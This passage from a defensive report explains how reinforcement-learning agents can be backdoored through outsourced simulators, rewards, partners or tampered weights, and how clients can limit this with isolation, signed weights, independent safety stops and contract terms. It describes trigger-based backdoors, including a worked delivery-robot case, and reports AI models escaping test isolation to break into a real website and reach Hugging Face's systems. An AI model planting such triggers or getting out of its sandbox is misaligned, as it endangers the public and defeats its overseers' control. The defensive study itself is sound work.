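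*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a similar method, grail Proof, for rejecting rollouts from outdated or altered checkpoints. The method makes a four-byte fingerprint for each token from 32 of the network's internal signals and adjusts the tolerance for different hardware.

Both methods protect whoever runs the update step from the people who supply the rollouts. A client that outsources the whole run also needs protection from whoever runs that step. The client could require the trainer to commit to every rollout and its fingerprints, then check a sample of the rollouts and replay a sample of the updates. This would combine existing methods, but tests of each method on its own don't show what resources the combination would need or how much cheating it would detect.

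Even then, the client would know only that the policy wrote the answers. An office agent also reads web pages and the output of its tools, and a TOPLOC-style check would not verify that text. If a page contained a trigger and the agent responded by copying a file, the fingerprints would still match.

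## Separating and isolating the parts of the training pipeline

A training run can be recorded accurately and still produce a backdoored agent if the simulator's author built the backdoor in. If the same author also supplies the test environment, they can leave the trigger out of it. A client can divide the work so that no outside party can both plant a behaviour and certify its absence. Accountants call this separation of duties. One employee approves a payment and another sends it, so theft takes two dishonest people.

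Dividing the work among several parties forces an attacker to corrupt more of them and limits what each can reach, but it doesn't find backdoors. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, says that attacks by someone who controls the training code or its settings remain hard to mitigate, and that designing models to withstand them is "a critical open problem". It suggests treating a model as an untrusted component and building the rest of the system so that harmful outputs do less damage.

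### From the simulator to the final test

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues wrote Daze as a wrapper, a thin layer of code around a benign simulator, and left the physics unchanged. A reviewer who read only the physics engine would therefore miss it. The reviewer has to read all the code between the agent's command and the observation that comes back, then confirm that the program in use was built from that code. One way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which the vendor supplies the components and instructions, and the client builds the program and compares its hash with the vendor's. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the New Zealand edition of guidance shared by cyber agencies in eight countries, recommends reproducible builds for models and software.

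The client then pins the version by recording its hash and refusing to train with any other build. This stops an author who submits a clean version for review and sends a corrupted update a month later. Pinning also delays security fixes, so somebody has to review updates promptly, and it keeps any backdoor the reviewer missed.

The client should also calculate the rewards itself and pass them straight to the update step. This rules out TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept, but not Daze, which punishes the agent through events in the simulation. The client's formula also depends on what the simulator reports, so if the simulator omits a collision, the client's program won't deduct the 50 points. The client can check for omitted collisions by calculating from the recorded positions whether two vehicles overlapped.

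Supplied environments should run without a network connection, passwords or access keys. An environment with no connection can't fetch a new trigger after the inspection or send its author a copy of the policy. NCSC-NZ recommends keeping outside data on dedicated isolated systems until it passes tests, and giving software only the permissions it needs. The same restrictions suit practice opponents. A client could also accept opponents only as parameter files. This would have excluded SCAB's opponent, which needed extra program code.

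Isolation can fail without anyone noticing. A commentary in SC Media describes a test that the firm Irregular ran for OpenAI. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did. A fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real site. In a separate case, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test through a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched packages, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A client should therefore try to connect to the internet from inside the environment before training starts, and install any necessary packages in advance. Even perfect isolation leaves open the channel that Daze and SCAB use, because the agent can't learn without observations.

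Rollouts and updates should use separate accounts. Rollout machines need permission to read the policy and add records, and the update machine needs permission to read those records and write new weights. With only these permissions, an environment that breaks out of its sandbox can't overwrite a checkpoint. An intruder on a rollout machine can still falsify the records, and a corrupted rollout buffer like the one in TrojanentRL would be installed on the update machine with the rest of the training software. The client should also choose the random seed. NIST describes an attack in which someone who controls the random numbers used in training makes the model worse on chosen classes.

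Requiring two people to approve changes to the reward code, simulator version and software libraries prevents a bribed employee or a thief with one password from making them alone. Preferably, an employee of the client approves the trainer's changes. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA, the FBI and other authorities, recommends that anyone who revises training data sign the revision. The signature identifies who made the change, but doesn't show that anyone else read it. A reviewer who receives dozens of routine updates a week may approve them all without checking them. A trainer who owns the machines can also ignore the procedure, and the client would need a replay audit to discover this.

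The client should keep logs of all this that nobody can secretly change. NSA recommends a signed ledger that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. Logs help after someone discovers a trigger, though they don't prevent an attack. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack on a deployed model back to the training examples responsible. In reinforcement learning, those examples include the rollouts, so the client has to keep them too.

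To protect checkpoints and finished weights, the trainer signs each file's hash, and the client checks the signature to confirm that the file hasn't changed. This check would reveal the change if a thief used InfrectroRL on the file during delivery. The trainer must keep the signing key away from the server that stores the file, or an intruder there could edit the weights and sign them again. NCSC-NZ warns that such checks don't cover changes made before publication. A malicious trainer can therefore put a valid signature on a backdoored agent.

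Hashes protect training data in a similar way. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can replace what it contains. According to NSA, an attacker could buy enough addresses to poison one such dataset for as little as $60. If the dataset's publisher lists a hash for each item, the client can discard any item that has changed. NSA also recommends checking the data store's certificate before each training run and stopping the run if the check fails.

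The last step is to test the agent in an environment whose builder supplied nothing used in training, so that the simulator's author can't arrange for its own product to pass. The trainer shouldn't see the test scenes in advance. The client should also ask the tester for a bill of materials (a list of components) to check that the training and test environments have no components in common. This test can still miss a rare trigger, but the client can run the search methods from *PolicyCleanse* and *Plan2Cleanse* in an environment the suspect doesn't influence.

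### Training the agent again with a second supplier

A client that distrusts its trainer can hire another one to start again. The second trainer needs to start from new random weights or a different model, because a backdoor often survives further training of the delivered agent. Starting again roughly doubles the cost of training, and the second trainer could be dishonest too.

The client can compare the two agents by showing both the same observations and investigating sharp disagreements. Honest agents also disagree, as when one steers left around a bollard and the other steers right. A robot that averaged their commands would drive into the bollard, so slowing down is a more useful response to disagreement. NSA recommends combining several distinct models so that the majority stays accurate if poisoned data affects only some of them. NCSC-NZ also suggests comparing models, but says the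 expense may make this impractical when the risk is low.

Deep Partition Aggregation, one of the methods NIST lists, splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each part and combines their outputs by vote. A client could give each environment vendor its own part. Suppose the vote among five models is four to one to brake. If one vendor's trigger changes a vote from "brake" to "accelerate", braking still wins by three to two, but two corrupt vendors could reverse the result. Each model also learns from only a fifth of the data, so it would probably be less capable. NIST notes that researchers designed most defences of this kind for image classifiers.

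None of this helps if both trainers use the same corrupted simulator. In the Daze experiments on Reacher, the attack success rate had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points across five agents trained from different random seeds, so two suppliers who trained in that simulator would almost certainly deliver agents with the same trigger and target action. The agents would agree when the trigger appeared, and their agreement would reassure the client.

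Suppose there is a 2% chance that any given trainer is malicious and a 1% chance that a simulator is. The chance that two unconnected trainers are both malicious is

$$0.02 \times 0.02 = 0.04\%$$

If the two agents share a simulator, there is still a 1% chance that both have the same backdoor, which is 25 times higher than if they don't share one. Other shared components carry the same risk because, as Vyas and colleagues point out, every agent trained with a compromised component can inherit its backdoor. Vendors often sell the same environment to several customers, so a client should compare its suppliers' bills of materials before paying for a second opinion.

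### Limiting what the deployed agent can do

A client can also reduce the harm from a backdoor that it never finds. For each attempt to use the backdoor,

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{trigger reaches agent}) \times P(\text{agent obeys}) \times \text{harm from obeying}$$

Training determines how likely the agent is to obey. The client can lower the other two quantities after delivery without knowing the trigger.

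For example, suppose an attacker shows the trigger to a robot 100 times and the robot makes the attacker's chosen movement 92 times, close to the success rate of Daze in simulation. If an independent safety system blocks 95% of these movements, about five get through. A repair that cut the trigger's success rate to 40% but added no safety system would let 40 through. The calculation assumes that the attacker can't predict when the safety system will fail; an attacker who could would get more movements through.

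Restricting the agent's actions is often the easiest protection to add. A speed cap on a robot applies to every command, whatever caused it. An office agent that can send files only to approved addresses can't leak them directly to an attacker's server, although it might still email private information to an approved recipient. These restrictions have to run outside the model, in software that the supplier can't change.

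An independent safety stop needs its own sensor and a simple program that the trainer didn't write. If it used the agent's camera and image-processing software, a single fault could disable both the agent and the stop. The stop also has to detect the kind of harm the agent causes. One that checks only speed and force wouldn't have triggered when Zhang and colleagues' industrial arms dropped parts.

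Filtering the agent's inputs makes triggers harder to deliver. An office agent rarely needs the invisible text on a web page, so the client can remove it. A file path containing a company's name is harder to filter, because the agent needs the path to do its work. Similarly, a robot can't ignore every unusual object beside the road.

Staged release limits how many agents an attacker can exploit at once. The client deploys a few, watches what they do and adds more if nothing goes wrong. A patient attacker can wait for the full release, so a first month without problems is only weak evidence that there is no deliberate backdoor. The method is better at exposing ordinary faults and triggers that occur by accident. Keeping the previous version ready also lets the client switch back if the new one misbehaves.

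### A delivery robot from order to street

Suppose the firm that ordered driving software for its delivery robot now wants a fleet of 200. It hires one company to build a simulator for $150,000 and another to train the agent for $80,000. (The figures in this example are invented.) The firm writes the reward function and runs it on its own server. PPO doesn't need the rewards until a batch of rollouts is complete, so the trainer can send the rollout records to that server once per batch.

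The simulator company doesn't want to hand over its source code. The two sides agree on an outside reviewer, who reads the code at the company's office, builds the program and gives the firm the build's hash. The trainer runs that build offline, signs the checkpoints and keeps the rollouts. A robotics laboratory with no ties to either company sets up a test course in a car park.

The firm considers having a second trainer train the agent again in the same simulator for another $80,000, but this would protect it only against the first trainer. Adding a second simulator would bring the extra cost to $230,000. The firm decides to spend $50,000 on kerb locks for all 200 robots. Each lock has a laser scanner and a short program that the policy can't override. The program cuts power to the wheels at the kerb unless the road is clear.

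The firm also caps the robot's speed. If a robot takes $t$ seconds to react and then slows at a rate $a$, its stopping distance from speed $v$ is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The robot needs 0.86 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, if it reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. At twice that speed it needs 2.85 metres, so the cap makes the stop more reliable.

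Suppose the simulator company is malicious and the reviewer misses the hidden code. The agent learns to accelerate when it sees a foam cross. The rewards are correct, the signatures are valid, and a replay in the same simulator gives the recorded result. The car park test has no foam cross, so the robot passes that too. The firm puts ten robots on the street for the first month.

When the attacker hangs the cross beside a crossing, the policy commands full speed in front of an approaching van. The lock holds the robot at the kerb and records the command to enter a blocked road. The firm checks the camera images, finds the cross and searches the stored rollouts for it. The backdoor is still in the policy, but it has only delayed a parcel, and the firm now knows about it.

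The lock wouldn't stop every version of this attack. A simulator company that knew about the lock could choose "stop" as the target action and leave a robot standing in the middle of the road. The firm could have a simple program drive the few metres across instead of the policy, but the robot would then be worse at dealing with surprises, such as a swerving cyclist.

A malicious trainer could write anything into the weights, so inspecting the simulator and calculating the rewards wouldn't protect the firm, though an audit might catch the tampering. If someone altered the policy file on the download server, the signature would no longer match and each robot would reject the file. The kerb lock works the same way no matter who corrupted the policy.

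### Protections against five kinds of attacker

Each entry in the table is for a client that applies the protection correctly and uses no other. Entries marked E are based on an experiment, and those marked R are based on reasoning about how the attack works. A "partner supplier" supplies a practice opponent or teammate.

| Protection | Trainer with full control | Reward tamperer | Simulator author | Partner supplier | Thief who edits delivered weights |
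|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client calculates the rewards | No (R) | Yes (R) | No (E) | No (E) | No (E) |
| Client inspects and fixes the simulator | No (R) | No (R) | Partly (R) | No (R) | No (R) |
| Isolated environments and separate accounts | No (R) | Partly (R) | No (E) | No (E) | No (R) |
| Signed weights | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | Yes (R) |
| Ordinary performance test in a clean environment | Seldom (E) | Seldom (E) | Seldom (E) | Partly (E) | Partly (E) |
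| New training by a second supplier in the same simulator | Yes (R) | Yes (R) | No (E) | Only with a different partner (R) | Yes (R) |
| New training with a different simulator, software and partner | Yes (R) | Yes (R) | Yes (R) | Yes (R) | Yes (R) |
| Limits on the deployed agent | Less harm (R) | Less harm (R) | Less harm (R) | Less harm (R) | Less harm (R) |

Most of the experimental entries are failures, because researchers usually design an attack to get past a particular arrangement. The successes are supported mainly by reasoning rather than experiments. The argument for signed weights is very strong, since it relies on well-tested cryptography. The argument for inspecting a simulator is weaker, because the Daze study didn't test whether reviewers could find the hidden code. The entries for new training assume that the second supplier is honest and hasn't suffered the same intrusion.

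### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance covers many of these practices, though it deals mainly with datasets and model files. The 2026 joint guidance has chapters on data, models, software, hardware and outside services, but none on simulators or reward functions. A client that followed it could quarantine a vendor's dataset and verify every file, but still train in a simulator like the one in Daze.

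The guidance began as an Australian publication, and seven agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States joined the March revision (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The additions include quarantining and testing data before use, according to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026). The guidance also recommends a registry of approved model versions, monitoring of inputs and outputs, and file formats that hold only weights. An ordinary model file can contain code that runs when someone opens it. NCSC-NZ says the weights-only formats rarely have significant drawbacks.

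The NSA recommends asking suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data. This would help against a careless supplier, but an honest supplier can't rule out a backdoor it doesn't know about, and a malicious one will sign the certification anyway.

Some of NSA's advice fits backdoors poorly. If there are few poisoned examples, NSA proposes adding clean data until it outnumbers them, but Guo and colleagues' GRPO experiments suggest that this might not help much. NSA also says that abrupt changes in performance are more likely to indicate an attack than slow ones, but a well-made backdoor causes no change until somebody uses the trigger.

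NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls supply-chain poisoning an open problem and recognises outsourced training as a way for an attacker to alter a model's design. NIST's page still lists the March 2025 edition. In January 2026, NIST held a workshop on a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, and it is also developing security controls for AI systems.

NCSC-NZ matches the 2026 guidance to the entry on AI supply-chain compromise in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, so a client can use that entry as a common name for the threat in contracts and incident reports. Vyas and colleagues base their threat model on SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering between the source code and the finished package. Under SLSA, a builder can provide a signed statement of where a package came from and how it was built. This statement could reveal that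 someone had replaced a rollout buffer after its publication, but not that its original author was malicious.

On 1 May 2026, cyber agencies in five countries published a guide to adopting AI agents carefully, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. The guide is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate these systems, particularly in critical infrastructure.

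### What a contract should require

Technical limits work only if the supplier agrees to them, so a client should negotiate access before signing. NCSC-NZ recommends writing audit rights and continuity requirements into contracts, and ensuring that suppliers report security incidents when they discover them. For a training contract, audit rights should cover the simulator's source code, the reward code, the software versions and a sample of the rollouts, since a summary written by the trainer is much less useful.

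A contract should also deal with faults that a supplier discovers later. Irregular traced the disclosures from several of its customers to the same underlying fault in one test scenario. Anthropic, reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, found three in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations it contacted hadn't noticed. The SC Media commentary therefore recommends three terms for testing contracts:

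- The supplier keeps a dated record of each run, including the environment's version, its actual network access and the model's configuration.
- The supplier notifies every customer whose runs used a faulty component, even if it found the fault during another customer's work.
- The customer can ask the supplier to check its past runs against a newly discovered fault.

These terms suit training contracts equally well. A training record should also identify the simulator build, the reward code, the software libraries and any practice partners. The supplier should keep this record for as long as the agent is in use, since someone may discover a trigger years after delivery.

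Suppliers can reasonably object that an environment vendor's source code may be its main asset, and that a trainer's logs can reveal methods it wants to hide from competitors. An outside reviewer can often solve this, as in the delivery-robot case. To notify customers, a supplier only needs internal records of which customers used which version, and it doesn't have to reveal who else was affected. To keep minor bugs from becoming formal incidents, the contract can limit notification to serious faults in components that the customer's runs used.

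The storage needed for records depends heavily on the agent. Suppose a robot's policy has 5 million parameters, each stored in 4 bytes. With the two running averages that AdamW keeps, a checkpoint takes about 60 megabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints take 60 gigabytes. Two million camera images of 10 kilobytes each add another 20 gigabytes. This all fits on an inexpensive hard drive. For a language model with 30 billion parameters, the weights might take 60 gigabytes and the two averages 240 gigabytes, so even 100 checkpoints would take 30 terabytes. A trainer could reasonably charge for that storage, or keep fewer checkpoints, which would make replay audits slower.

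Small suppliers may find audits expensive, and small clients may lack the bargaining power to demand them. A client that can't access the simulator's code or the training records can still restrict the agent's actions and install its own safety stop, because neither requires the supplier's permission.

Contract terms protect a client best when the supplier is compromised but honest, because such a supplier wants to find the fault and can use the records to do so. A malicious supplier will accept a disclosure clause and then break it. The client may be able to sue if it finds out, but by then the agent will already be in use.
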